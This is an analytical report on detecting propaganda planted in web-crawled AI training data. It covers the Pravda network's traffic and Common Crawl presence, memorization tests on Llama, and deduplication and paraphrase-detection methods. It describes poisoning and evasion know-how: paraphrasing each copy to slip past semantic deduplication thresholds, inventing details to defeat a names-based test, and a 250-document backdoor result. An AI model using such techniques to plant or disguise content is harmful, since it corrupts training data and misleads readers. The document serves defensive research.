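Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks by looking for domains whose images had changed and that had been bought after the dataset's release. In CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned images, they checked the domains with more than ten images. When they compared what the images showed, only one domain matched. A speculator had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to an image file, found two more. In both cases, the DNS record had lapsed but the original owner still had the domain, and the images were the same but in a new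 format.

Changed images were too common in LAION-400M to be a useful sign of planted content. By August 2022, 75% of its domains (4.2 million of 5.6 million) had at least one. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious. This doesn't rule out a small attack. Even if they had inspected 3,000 of the 4.2 million domains at random and found nothing malicious, up to about one in 1,000 could still have been malicious, or 4,200 domains.

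Innocent sales produce the same signature. A business may close and sell its domain name, or a speculator may fill an old domain with advertising. The replacement content is therefore better evidence than the change itself, especially if the new owner kept the URLs listed in a dataset and changed only the content at those URLs.

### What registration records show in 2026

Carlini and colleagues looked up owners through WHOIS, the old system for querying registration records. Registries and registrars no longer have to offer WHOIS for generic suffixes such as .com and .org. Since 28 January 2025, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has treated the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) as the definitive source. IETF's *The current state of RDAP* (2026) reports that RDAP overtook WHOIS in monthly queries in June 2025, and that about 60% of country suffixes offer RDAP, though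 they have no general obligation to do so. The "-news.ru" sites had a country suffix, and the five Pravda sites were all under .com.

Owners' names largely disappeared from public domain records after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, and RDAP did not bring them back. Under ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), a query for a generic domain must still return the creation date, the registrar, the owner's country and any listed name servers, which tell other computers where to find the domain's addresses. Where privacy law requires it, the registrar removes the owner's name, street, postcode and phone number and replaces the email address with a web form or an anonymous address. It may do the same for other owners if it has a commercial reason. An organisation's name appears if the owner agrees to publish it.

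Hidden fields in registration records can create false matches. Two records may both contain the word "REDACTED", or the address of a privacy service that registers domains for many customers, without having the same owner. A program that compares records has to discard these values first. Hiding the owner is also weak evidence, because the registrar may do it without being asked.

An investigator can ask the registrar for hidden registration data. The registrar must acknowledge a properly completed request within two business days and normally answer within 30 days of the acknowledgement, but it may refuse if it explains why.

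RDAP is less useful for finding domains that have changed owners. A draft of ICANN's *RDAP Response Profile* requires registration and expiry dates but makes the date of the last transfer optional, and "transfer" here means a move to another registrar. The date of the last update doesn't reliably show a change of owner, since it also changes when an owner switches name servers.

If a domain expires completely and someone registers it again, it gets a new creation date. An investigator who finds archived pages from before that date knows that the earlier registration ended, although the same owner may have bought the domain back. If the owner sells the domain before it expires, the creation date stays the same. A domain from 2009 may then look like a long-established site even though its present owner bought it last month. To detect such a sale, the investigator has to find older copies of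 the registration record or a sudden change in the name servers, hosting and content.

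## Output far beyond any readership

Shared servers and registration records can show that one party runs a group of sites, but seldom why. The argument about the Pravda network's purpose relies heavily on traffic. The network has published millions of articles but attracts very few visitors, so several investigators have concluded that its operator intends the articles for crawlers and language models. However, pages can go unread for many other reasons.

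### Visits per article

The measure compares the visits a site receives with the articles it publishes over the same period:

visits per article = visits to the site / articles published

A low value means that output far exceeds readership. The value is only an average, since one visitor may read five articles and another may leave from the homepage. Some visits also go to articles from earlier months, so new articles may have even fewer readers than the value suggests.

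VIGINUM's report on Portal Kombat gives article counts and traffic estimates for the five original Pravda sites. The sites published 152,464 articles in the 89 days from 23 June to 19 September 2023, or about 51,400 every 30 days. The traffic estimates are for November 2023 and come from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. The French site had 10,700 visits, the Polish one 17,600, the German one 34,400, the English one 36,700 and the Spanish one 55,000. The total is 154,400, or about three visits per article if the sites published at the same rate in November as in the summer. If they published half as much, there were about six visits per article.

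A later site aimed at the United States had far fewer visits per article. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 3,474 articles there in 48 hours. At that rate, the site would publish about 54,000 articles in a month. Similarweb estimated that it had 955 visits in December 2024, or one for every 56 articles, and that they averaged 29 seconds, which adds up to less than eight hours. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the 48 hours began on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, when there was more American news than usual to copy.

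### How far to trust the traffic estimates

Similarweb can't see the server logs of a site that doesn't share them, so it estimates traffic partly from a sample of internet users. Its accuracy for a small site depends on how many visits the sample happens to catch. If the sample catches a share p of all visits, and the visits are independent, the relative standard error for a site with V visits is

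1 / √(p × V)

The table assumes the sample catches one visit in 1,000. That share is invented, but the table shows how quickly the error grows as sites get smaller.

| Estimate | Visits in the sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five Pravda sites together, 154,400 visits | 154 | 8% |
| Spanish site, 55,000 | 55 | 13% |
| French site, 10,700 | 11 | 31% |
| US site, 955 | 1 | about 100% |

The real errors are probably larger, because one person often makes several visits and the sample may represent some countries better than others. An estimate of 955 visits therefore means little more than "very few". Even if the US site's true traffic were ten times the estimate, the site would still publish more than five articles per visit at its January rate. The same error would matter more for the five sites of 2023, which would then have had 30 visits per article. That may not be unusual for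 a small news site.

These estimates are also meant to count human visitors, so they cannot show how often crawlers visit. The operator's server logs would record both, but investigators rarely have access to them.

### How much the network publishes

The American Sunlight Project estimated the whole network's output from a random sample of ten of its 97 sites. In 48 hours, the sampled sites published a mean of 213.4 articles each, ranging from 3 (Guinea-Bissau) to 1,112 (the Serbian-language site). The project multiplied this mean by the number of sites to get 20,273 articles per 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year. The 48-hour figure corresponds to 95 sites, however, and 97 would give about 20,700.

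The slip hardly matters, because the sample is too small for a precise estimate. The Serbian-language site alone supplied more than half of the sampled articles. One standard error in either direction gives a range of roughly 10,000 to 31,000 articles per 48 hours. The American Sunlight Project considers its figure an underestimate because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the US site, which published more than all ten sampled sites combined. In its announcement of the report, the project gives a rounder figure of at least 3 million articles a year.

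DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* presents a database of more than 3.7 million articles from the network. This is the total since the network began, whereas the American Sunlight Project's 3.6 million is a yearly rate. Both figures can be right if output rose quickly, which is plausible because the network had added dozens of sites.

DFRLab counted 394,400 articles aimed at France, the largest share, although the French site had the fewest visits of the original five. An operator following demand would have favoured Spanish readers, but this one may have had other reasons to concentrate on France, or more French-language material to copy.

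Centrum.cz reports that Katharina Bews, a data journalist at NDR, counted more than 800,000 articles on the German site since June 2023, or about 730 a day over three years. She found that Telegram channels made up 80% of the sources and concluded that the articles are meant mainly for chatbots. By June 2026, however, the site had slowed to about 100 articles a day. If it still had the 34,400 monthly visits that Similarweb estimated for 2023, it would now receive about 11 visits per article, compared with 1.6 at its average publishing rate. An operator can therefore make a site's visits per article look more normal by publishing less, even if its readership doesn't grow.

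### Small followings and poor design

The network has hardly any audience on social media either. The American Sunlight Project found 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' homepages, with a median of 8 subscribers. Only eight channels had more than 30, and the largest had 864. The 12 linked X accounts that still worked had a median of 20 followers, and all of them followed one another. The project also found seven X accounts linked from other language versions of the sites. If all 19 follow one another, each has 18 followers from within the network, and four of the 12 had 18 followers in total. The typical account would then have about two followers from outside.

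The sites are also awkward to use. They have no search function, photos and videos overlap, and scrolling down the homepage sometimes loads nothing. An article on the Taiwan site calls the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", an error from machine-translating the Russian abbreviation. The American Sunlight Project contrasts these sites with that of the Russian state broadcaster RT, which has clear menus and a working search, and argues that an operator who wanted readers would have built something better.

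The argument is weaker than it looks, because a misplaced photo doesn't help a crawler. The defects suggest that nobody maintains the pages carefully, which is as likely in a low-budget operation aimed at people as in one aimed at machines. There is also some evidence that the operator wants readers. Kateryna Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media, reports that the German site now has an invitation to subscribe to its channel on Max, a Russian messaging app. But adding that line to a template takes almost no work, so it doesn't show much effort to attract readers.

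A text can also have many readers even if few people visit the Pravda site that carries it. *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, examined 25 Telegram channels that supply the network's Spanish sites. One of them has about 25,000 subscribers, and more than 9,000 of its posts appeared on Pravda between November 2024 and May 2025. Any comparison of output with readership therefore has to refer to the copies, since the originals were written for an existing audience. Some of the network's sources are much smaller, though. VIGINUM found that the French site drew on a channel with only 474 subscribers.

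### What reached Common Crawl

If the operator publishes for crawlers, the number of pages they copy matters more than the number of visits. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports an audit of Common Crawl for content from several propaganda operations. The whole archive held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

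DFRLab attributes this partly to two files on the site, robots.txt and a sitemap. Robots.txt tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit and can point them to the sitemap, which lists the addresses of the site's pages so that crawlers can find them without following links. The increase became steep in November 2024, which leads DFRLab to think that Common Crawl's program had also begun to rate the domain more highly.

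The starting figure may be low simply because the English site had changed its address. DFRLab searched for news-pravda.com, but the site originally used pravda-en.com, and the network had moved to the new domain by June 2024. The count would miss any copies made under the old address. A new domain also starts with few incoming links, which Common Crawl uses to help choose what to visit. Part of the growth from 37 to 40,000 would probably have occurred at any busy site that had recently changed its address.

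The number of pages in the sitemap grew much faster than the number in the archive. DFRLab's database lists 257,800 articles from the main English site, so Common Crawl had copied at most about a sixth of them.

Even if all 40,000 archived pages had been in one snapshot the size of August 2026's, they would have made up less than 0.002% of it. DFRLab acknowledges the small share but still expects the pages to "almost certainly" skew models' answers about Russian foreign policy. The audit doesn't support that much confidence, because it counts pages before any filtering. The Olmo team kept about 1.2% of the documents it started with, and at that rate about 500 of the 40,000 pages would remain. DFRLab cites the experiment in which 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, but that experiment tied a rare trigger to gibberish, so it is weak evidence about models' opinions on a war that thousands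 of other sites cover.

DFRLab's results for Glassbridge show how a site's design can keep its articles out of a web crawl. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent outlets. Many of these sites send an almost empty page, and a script in the visitor's browser then loads the article. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running scripts. DFRLab checked several archived Glassbridge pages and found no article text.

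This is evidence that whoever designed the Glassbridge sites did not have Common Crawl in mind. The evidence that Pravda's designers did is much weaker. Pravda's articles load without a script and are listed in its sitemap, but the same is true of many ordinary news sites, whose owners provide sitemaps for Google. These traits make a site easy to crawl but don't show which crawler its owner wanted to attract.

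### Whether a model had learned the text

DFRLab also tested whether any of this material had been included in a model's training data. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that was not trained as an assistant and continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

The results varied by operation:

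| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge articles | Empty pages | Not reproduced |
| Press releases carried on Glassbridge sites | Readable pages | One almost word for word, and contact details from others |

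DFRLab could not answer the question about Pravda with this test, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab chose an old model because few developers release large base models, and it describes the model as roughly two generations behind the current leading systems. It also warns that Meta filters and deduplicates its data, so a page in Common Crawl may not have been used in training, and that a completion test cannot reconstruct a training set.

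The successful completions don't prove that the text came through the pages DFRLab found. DFRLab considers the many archived copies the likely reason why the model could complete the RT article. But deduplication could reduce 17 copies of one page to one, and RT's claims about the laboratories circulated widely, so copies on other sites may have mattered more. The press release that the model reproduced came from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, and was also on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model could have learned it there without training on a Glassbridge page.

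A failed completion is just as hard to interpret. Models memorize passages mainly when those passages recur in the training data, and a site with 10,000 different articles may have only one or two copies of each. The Doppelgänger result shows only that the model had not memorized the articles DFRLab tried. Those articles may still have been in its training data and influenced it in ways that a test for exact wording can't detect.

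In a more recent study, chatbots that search the web rarely cited the Pravda network despite its large output. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* summarises the study, in which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence examined 31,739 chatbot answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Of the 4,531 citations of sources that the study classed as hostile, 44 (1%) were to the Pravda network. The chatbots cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often. The count is weak evidence about the network's success because it leaves out claims that chatbots repeated without citing the network. It is also not evidence about the network's purpose, since the operator may have hoped for more.

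### Other reasons to publish what nobody reads

Unread output is partly a sign of automation, whatever the automation is for. A program that copies and translates Telegram posts can produce its thousandth article of the day for almost nothing, so its owner has no reason to stop at the number people want to read. Inferring that unread articles are meant for machines means assuming that people publish only as much as they expect someone to read, which was reasonable when every article took a journalist several hours.

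Advertising farms, which fill pages with cheap text to sell advertising space, also publish in bulk, but they need visitors. At an assumed $5 per 1,000 visits, the US site's 955 visits would have earned about $5 in a month, and the five sites of 2023 about $770 together. Advertising therefore doesn't explain well why a network would continue for years with so few visits, although it could explain a farm that has just started or is about to fail. An investigator can check the pages for advertising code, which an advertising farm needs.

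Search spam is a much stronger rival explanation. A spammer may publish thousands of pages in the hope that each will rank first for one obscure query, and would expect only a few visits to each. Other spammers publish pages only to link to a customer's site and raise its position in search results. Those pages are meant for a search engine's ranking program rather than for people or a language model. VIGINUM's tests fit the first kind of spam. The French Pravda site did not appear near the top for general terms such as "France Ukraine", but it came first for the narrow query "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023.

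Tigerweb's founder, Shevchenko, also began his career in web development and search optimization around 2010, according to a profile by the EK StratCom Centre, a group of Russian exiles, relayed by Centrum.cz. Someone with that experience might well add sitemaps and target narrow queries out of habit. The American Sunlight Project counts the network's search optimization as evidence that it targets language models, because search engines and language models both involve automated readers. But most people who optimize a site for search want to reach the humans who use the search engine, so the optimization is at least as good evidence that the network targets people.

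Machine translation can lower the number of visits per article even when readership stays the same. A publisher that posts 300 articles a month and receives 30,000 visits averages 100 visits per article. If it adds automatic versions in 40 more languages and gains no readers, it has 12,300 pages and averages only 2.4 visits per page. Counting each article once, however many translations it has, corrects for this. It would also reduce the Pravda network's article count, since the American Sunlight Project found identical English articles on sites aimed at different countries, such as North Korea and Syria.

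A contractor may also publish for a client who pays by the article, in which case readership matters to the contractor only if the client checks it. VIGINUM suspects that Tigerweb worked for someone else, so this could explain the Pravda network's output. It does not rule out an interest in AI, since the leaked Social Design Agency plans, as Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* describes them, include both a target of about 500 edited articles a month and the aim of training AI platforms. Traffic figures can't settle the question, but contracts or reports to the client would.

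The American Sunlight Project lists two possible motives besides reaching language models. The operator may want to saturate the web so that people come across its claims, or to make a claim more believable by having it appear in several places. The project considers all three motives compatible but thinks automated readers are the most likely intended audience, partly because it dates the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT was released.

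The launch date is weaker evidence because the operator was already copying state media onto the older Portal Kombat sites before ChatGPT existed. The operator could later have repurposed the same system, but the launch date doesn't prove it.

Some traits would distinguish these explanations better. A site might show crawlers text that human visitors never see, or list thousands of articles in its sitemap that no menu or search result leads to. Instructions in robots.txt that invite AI crawlers in would be a more specific sign still, because an advertising farm or search spammer would have little use for them. Instructions that only name these crawlers would be weaker evidence, since many publishers name them to keep them out.

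### What a comparison group would have to show

The value of three visits per article as evidence depends on how many ordinary sites get so few. Neither VIGINUM nor the American Sunlight Project compared the network with a group of ordinary sites. The law requires courts and patent offices to publish large numbers of documents that almost nobody opens, and a library may put 100,000 scanned pages online for a few researchers.

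Suppose that 90% of planted news sites receive fewer than three visits per article. If 30% of comparable organic sites do too, the likelihood ratio is 3, which is weak evidence that a site is planted. The ratio rises to 90 if only 1% of organic sites get so few visits, but an investigator would need a large sample of organic sites to show that the share is that low. Even if none of 300 randomly chosen organic sites fell below three visits per article, the true share could still be about 1%.

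The group would also have to publish in a similar way to the suspected sites. Personal blogs are unsuitable, because someone who writes four posts a month needs only 12 visits to reach three per article. Automatic news aggregators, machine-translated news sites and small agencies that post their whole feed would make a fairer comparison. The investigator should use traffic estimates from the same company and month for both groups, so that any bias affects them equally, and count translations the same way for both.

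The planted sites in the comparison need to be ones that investigators found through evidence other than low readership, such as shared servers or leaked documents. If investigators found the sites because few people read them, every site in the sample would have low readership, and the 90% in the example would be far too high.

Such a comparison could show that unread output is more common among planted sites than among organic ones. To show that a site is meant for language models, researchers would also need a comparison group of known search spam sites. If spam sites have equally few visits per article, the measure can't distinguish a page written for Google's ranking program from one written for a training dataset.

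### Why a small planting escapes the measure

Someone who plants 250 pages over a year on a blog with 3,000 visits a month gets 144 visits per article, about 48 times the figure for the five Pravda sites. If the filters remove most planted pages, the planter may need to publish 8,000 to get 250 into a dataset, but that is still only 22 a day, which a small newsroom could match. Traffic estimates for a site with so few readers would also be too unreliable to reveal a mismatch between output and readership.

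A planter doesn't need their own site. They can post a comment under a popular newspaper article or add a false sentence to a Wikipedia entry. Neither has its own visit count, so an investigator who calculated the value for the whole page would be measuring the readership of the newspaper or encyclopedia.

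## What paraphrase and translation remove

An operator can use a language model to rewrite one article for each site. This removes the repeated wording but leaves the sites' servers, registration records and code unchanged. Investigators then have to compare the content of the articles, but independent reports of the same event also have similar content.

### Why word overlap fails

Suppose a program replaces each word of an article with probability p, independently of the others. A five-word shingle survives only if all five of its words do. If q is the proportion of shingles that survive and the text keeps its length, the Jaccard similarity of the two versions is

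J = q / (2 − q), where q = (1 − p)^5

If a program replaces 20% of the words, a shingle survives with probability 0.33 and the Jaccard similarity J falls to about 0.20. A MinHash search with 20 bands of 5 rows finds only about 0.6% of such pairs.

| Words replaced | Shingles that survive | Jaccard similarity | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 0.63 | 88% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.42 | 23% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.20 | 0.6% |
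| 30% | 17% | 0.09 | 0.01% |

The position of the changes matters as much as their number. If an editor replaces one continuous fifth of the article, almost 80% of the shingles survive, J is about 0.67, and the same search finds 94% of pairs. Lowering the threshold also helps to find altered copies. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media text with a threshold of cosine at least 0.2, which would still match an article after a program had replaced a quarter of its words at random.

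A detector that catches shortened copies can miss a language model's rewrites. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) made two kinds of copy from 200 news articles. They shortened each article as a newspaper shortens agency copy, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30%. They also asked a language model to retell each article as a different newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. Their MinHash detector linked 92% of the shortened copies to the originals. It linked none of the 200 rewrites by phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and none by two other models. The rewrites' median Jaccard similarity to the originals was between 0.04 and 0.06, about the same as after replacing 35% to 40% of the words at random.

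Older rewording programs left more of the text intact. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that the plagiarism checker Turnitin still found an average of 31% to 74% matching text in test documents that SpinBot and SpinnerChief had reworded, depending on the program and its settings.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how close the texts are in meaning. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of machine-written text, compared human texts with versions rewritten by language models. Their lexical overlap was only 0.463, but their semantic similarity was 0.886.

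Dataset builders use embeddings to remove duplicates that word matching misses. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. According to NVIDIA's documentation for a tool based on it, the program computes an embedding for every document and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. It then compares all pairs within each cluster, marks those above a similarity threshold as duplicates, and keeps one document from each group of duplicates. With 10,000 clusters of equal size, this would reduce the number of pairs of pages to compare in C4 from 65 quadrillion to 6.5 trillion.

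Builders usually set the threshold high because they don't want to lose useful documents. An example configuration from NVIDIA removes only documents with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more. *CuraWeb* gives 0.95 as a typical fixed threshold and replaces it with a gradual rule between 0.90 and 1.

Many rewrites fall below these thresholds. For the models Metales and colleagues tested, the median cosine similarity between a rewrite and its original was between 0.89 and 0.98, so more than half of the rewrites would survive a threshold of 0.99. A planter who paraphrases every copy gets far more copies into such a dataset than one who posts the same text everywhere.

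Embeddings of whole documents have the opposite weakness, since they can miss a copied passage inside a longer page. In *FindMyText*, Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on two kinds of text made from Wikipedia articles. Some texts contained a lightly edited passage from an article, surrounded by unrelated material. Others were whole articles that had been shuffled, padded and partly paraphrased until no long passage remained. The researchers wanted to find copied wording, so only the first kind counted as a match. The embedding search had an AUC of 0.000, so it ranked practically every rewritten article above every real copy, probably because the unrelated material had changed the embedding of the whole document. The researchers' own method, which looks for short word sequences that recur in the same order and at the same spacing, reached 0.998. An investigator needs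 both methods, since a planter can rewrite one article and paste a paragraph into another.

### Following a story across sites and languages

Embedding short passages instead of whole articles avoids part of this problem. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) used this approach to follow stories across 4,076 news sites, about half of them rated factually reliable by Media Bias/Fact Check. The study split 29 million articles, collected between January 2022 and July 2023, into 428 million passages of at most 100 words. It grouped the passages at a cosine threshold of 0.50 and discarded any cluster in which one site supplied half or more of the passages, which left 146,212 stories. An earlier version of the method, *Specious Sites* (2023), covered only unreliable sites.

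The researchers chose the threshold using article pairs that people had rated for whether they covered the same story. Their model's best F1 score on these pairs was 0.793. F1 combines precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches that the model finds. If the two were equal, about one reported match in five would be wrong, and the model would miss about one true match in five. The researchers also checked 30 finished clusters and estimated that 99.3% of the passages were in the right one. That check can't detect passages that were wrongly left out of the clusters.

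A shared story is not evidence of copying, so Hanley and colleagues also analysed the order in which sites published. They used an algorithm called NETINF, which assumes that each site took a story from exactly one other site and searches for the network of links that best explains the publication dates. They used the results to identify a group of right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers but belong to one company, Metric Media. The method doesn't require shared wording, so it could also find a network that paraphrases everything. However, if two newspapers subscribe to the same news agency and one always publishes a few hours after the other, the later one could appear to be copying. The rule against clusters dominated by one site would also discard a planted claim that had not yet spread to other sites.

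Comparing word sequences doesn't work across languages because a French translation of a Russian article shares almost no words with it. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, trained a model to match articles in 54 languages. They started with 24,871 news articles in ten languages and had GPT-4o rewrite each one three times, as if for a different website, and translate many of them. They used these examples to train the model to treat rewritten and translated versions as the same story. They also replaced the names in 10,000 articles and trained the model to rate the altered versions as less similar, so that it would distinguish similar events involving different people.

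On the test pairs in the original ten languages, the model's scores correlated at 0.816 with human ratings, accounting for about two thirds of the variation in the ratings. The scores are good enough to find candidates for a closer look. But people had rated whether two articles covered the same story, so a high score doesn't mean that one came from the other.

An investigator who has found a likely original can run it through common translation programs and compare the results with the suspected page word for word. A long passage that matches one program's output would be good evidence that the page came from that original. A mismatch would be weaker evidence against it, because the operator may have used an older version of the program or a language model.

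### Independent reports of the same event

Two reporters at the same press conference will write articles that are close in meaning even if neither reads the other's. Metales and colleagues compared rewrites with 11 pairs of articles they had confirmed as independent reports of one event. The median cosine similarity of the independent pairs was between 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the model, which overlaps with the range for rewrites. Similarity in meaning therefore can't establish that two texts have a common source.

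Names and numbers distinguish them better. A second reporter usually adds a witness, a figure or a quotation, while a program that only rewrites an article has nothing new to add. Metales and colleagues measure this with

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

where E(o) is the set of names, dates, amounts and quotations in the earlier text, E(r) is the same for the later text, and E(r) \ E(o) contains the items that occur only in the later one. N is thus the share of the later text's items that are new. The test flags the later text as a copy if N is below 0.4.

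To find out how often the test flags ordinary journalism, two of the researchers labelled 250 pairs of similar news articles without seeing the scores. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 pairs each shared a source, such as an agency story or a press release.

| Later text | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
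| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| News article from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report | 1% |

The likelihood ratio for a phi4 rewrite against an independent report is 91. This figure depends on a single false alarm among 100 pairs. The sample can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would lower the ratio to 18. An investigator has to check the results by hand even at a ratio of 91. If 20 of 1,000 articles about an event were rewrites of the same text, the test would flag about 18 of them along with about 10 independent reports.

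With thresholds that flagged 5% of a set of other news articles, the embedding models found between 46% and 75% of phi4's rewrites, compared with 91% for the names test. TF-IDF, an older method that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, separated the rewrites from the 100 independent reports as well as the best embedding model did, probably because names are mostly rare words.

Journalists who work from a press release leave a pattern opposite to a language model's. They add names of their own but often keep long passages, so comparing shingles was the best way to recognise their articles, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with about 0.6 for the names test. An investigator who doesn't know whether a person or a program did the rewriting should therefore use both tests.

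The results for language models are probably too favourable, because the researchers told all three to keep every name and number. A planter can instead tell a model to change them. An instruction to add three or four invented details was enough to lower the detection rate from 91% to 74%.

### Searching a store of known texts

Methods that give extra weight to rare words had also done well in an earlier study of paraphrase, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Krishna, Song and colleagues built a model called DIPPER to reword and reorder whole paragraphs, used it on machine-written texts, and tested several detectors with thresholds that misclassified 1% of human texts. Paraphrasing reduced the share of one model's texts recognised by DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detection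 of a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words, fell from 100% to 57.2%.

Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI companies store everything their models write and check suspected texts against that record. At the same error rate, a search of 15 million stored texts found 97.3% of the paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. BM25, a search formula that favours rare words, did better than embeddings (95.2% to 75.4% in one comparison). But it found less than a quarter of the paraphrases when the researchers searched with only 20 words.

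The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of such searches by 75%. It is unclear whether the texts kept their original meaning, and a planter gains nothing from an unrecognisable claim.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) tested whether a single paraphrased sentence is enough to identify its source document. GPT-5.4 reworded sentences of 20 to 50 words to avoid plagiarism, and several programs searched 10,000 documents for the source. Infini-gram, which searches for exact word sequences, ranked the right document first in 65.5% of cases. The paper's own method, which tolerates similar words, insertions and deletions, did so in 84.3%. Both rates would probably be lower in a full crawl, where many more documents would contain the same fragments.

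An investigator can build a store from articles already traced to a campaign, such as those in DFRLab's database of Pravda articles. The search can then find reworded versions on new sites, but it can't find the first articles of an unknown campaign. It also needs a short list of suspected pages, because the 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 21 million pages if it applied to the whole Common Crawl snapshot of August 2026.

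### Leftover instructions

A careless operator can leave much better evidence than similar names. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes CopyCop, a network of fake American, British and French news sites that the security company considers likely to be run from Russia. By March 2024, its twelve sites had published more than 19,000 articles. A language model had rewritten or translated many of them from reports by Fox News, Al Jazeera, French media and Russian outlets.

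More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction for the model to rewrite the text from a conservative position against the Macron government's policies. A note in another article listed the people and organisations that the model should present favourably or unfavourably. The company also found Cyrillic image file names, which it traced to headlines on the Russian site Gazeta.ru. A copied image nearly always appeared with text from the same article, so its file name led to the original even though the text had been translated.

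A reporter covering the same event independently would not produce such an instruction. It is a rare string that an exact search can find on other sites, and its wording shows what the operator wanted to change. But the 90 articles are only about 0.5% of the network's output, so the absence of an instruction is almost no evidence about a page's origin. Operators can also easily filter out these articles with a short program that rejects any text containing phrases from the instruction. CopyCop's operators were evidently slow to add such a filter. In a follow-up report the next month, Recorded Future (2024) found remnants of model output in headlines, along with more than 1,000 invented author profiles on 120 new sites.

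Other careless publishers leave similar traces. A newspaper may accidentally print a chatbot's closing remark after a journalist uses the chatbot to shorten a text. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes more than 200 sites, run by one group, whose code visibly contained the instructions for generating their articles. According to Axios, such operations often collect personal data and payments or sell advertising. A leftover instruction is therefore evidence of automation, and the same unusual instruction on several sites is evidence of common control. Only an instruction to slant the text, like those on CopyCop's sites, is good evidence of an attempt to influence opinion.

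Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites that year and reports evidence that the network now runs its own modified copies of Meta's Llama 3. No AI company has a store of what these copies write, so the defence Krishna and colleagues proposed can't work against them.

Of CopyCop's 35 new sites for American readers, 29 had so far published only rewritten news from other outlets rather than planted claims. Recorded Future believes the network typically keeps sites in this state until it needs them for a planted story. Until then, a search for known false claims will miss them, but a names test could link their articles to the originals.

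### Shared errors and inventions

Independent reporters may agree on what happened because they saw the same event, but that doesn't explain why they would make the same mistake. Scholars use shared errors to work out which medieval manuscripts descend from a common copy. Metales and colleagues list shared errors among the signals that could improve their method but did not test them, so the strength of this evidence is still a matter of judgement.

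If a rewrite keeps a wrong figure with probability 0.9, and one independent report in 50 would contain the same wrong figure, the likelihood ratio in favor of copying is 45. But if the police gave the wrong figure to every reporter, nearly all independent reports would contain it too, and the ratio would fall to about 1. An investigator has to look for a common source before treating the error as evidence of copying.

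Invented details are stronger evidence. In April 2024, a CopyCop site called the London Crier claimed that Ukraine's president had bought Highgrove House, a residence of King Charles, for £20 million. There was no sale for reporters to discover independently, so every page that gives the house and the price must derive from the invented story. But many of these pages may come from people who believed the story, and others from fact-checkers refuting it. The names test can't distinguish refutations from repetitions because both contain the same names and numbers. Hanley and colleagues' system also classifies whether a passage supports, opposes or is neutral towards its subject, which would help set the refutations aside.

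Translation errors can show which language a text came from. VIGINUM found a French text in which the name of a French minister, Colonna, had become "Colonne", the French word for "column". The Russian spelling of her name is also the Russian word for "column", so a program translating from Russian could easily make this mistake. A French journalist would be very unlikely to make it. But any site that automatically translates Russian news can make such errors, and they become rarer as translation programs improve.

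The order in which an article makes its points is weaker evidence than it may seem. Reporters put the most important point first and often tell the rest in the order it happened, so independent reports can easily have the same structure, even though six points can appear in 720 orders and random choices would rarely match. An operator can also change the order with almost no effort, since DIPPER already had a setting for it in 2023.

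Most of these traits help to rule out independent reporting, but few of them rule out an innocent rewrite:

| Trait shared by two texts | In independent reports | In innocent rewrites of one source |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Same order of points | Often | Yes |
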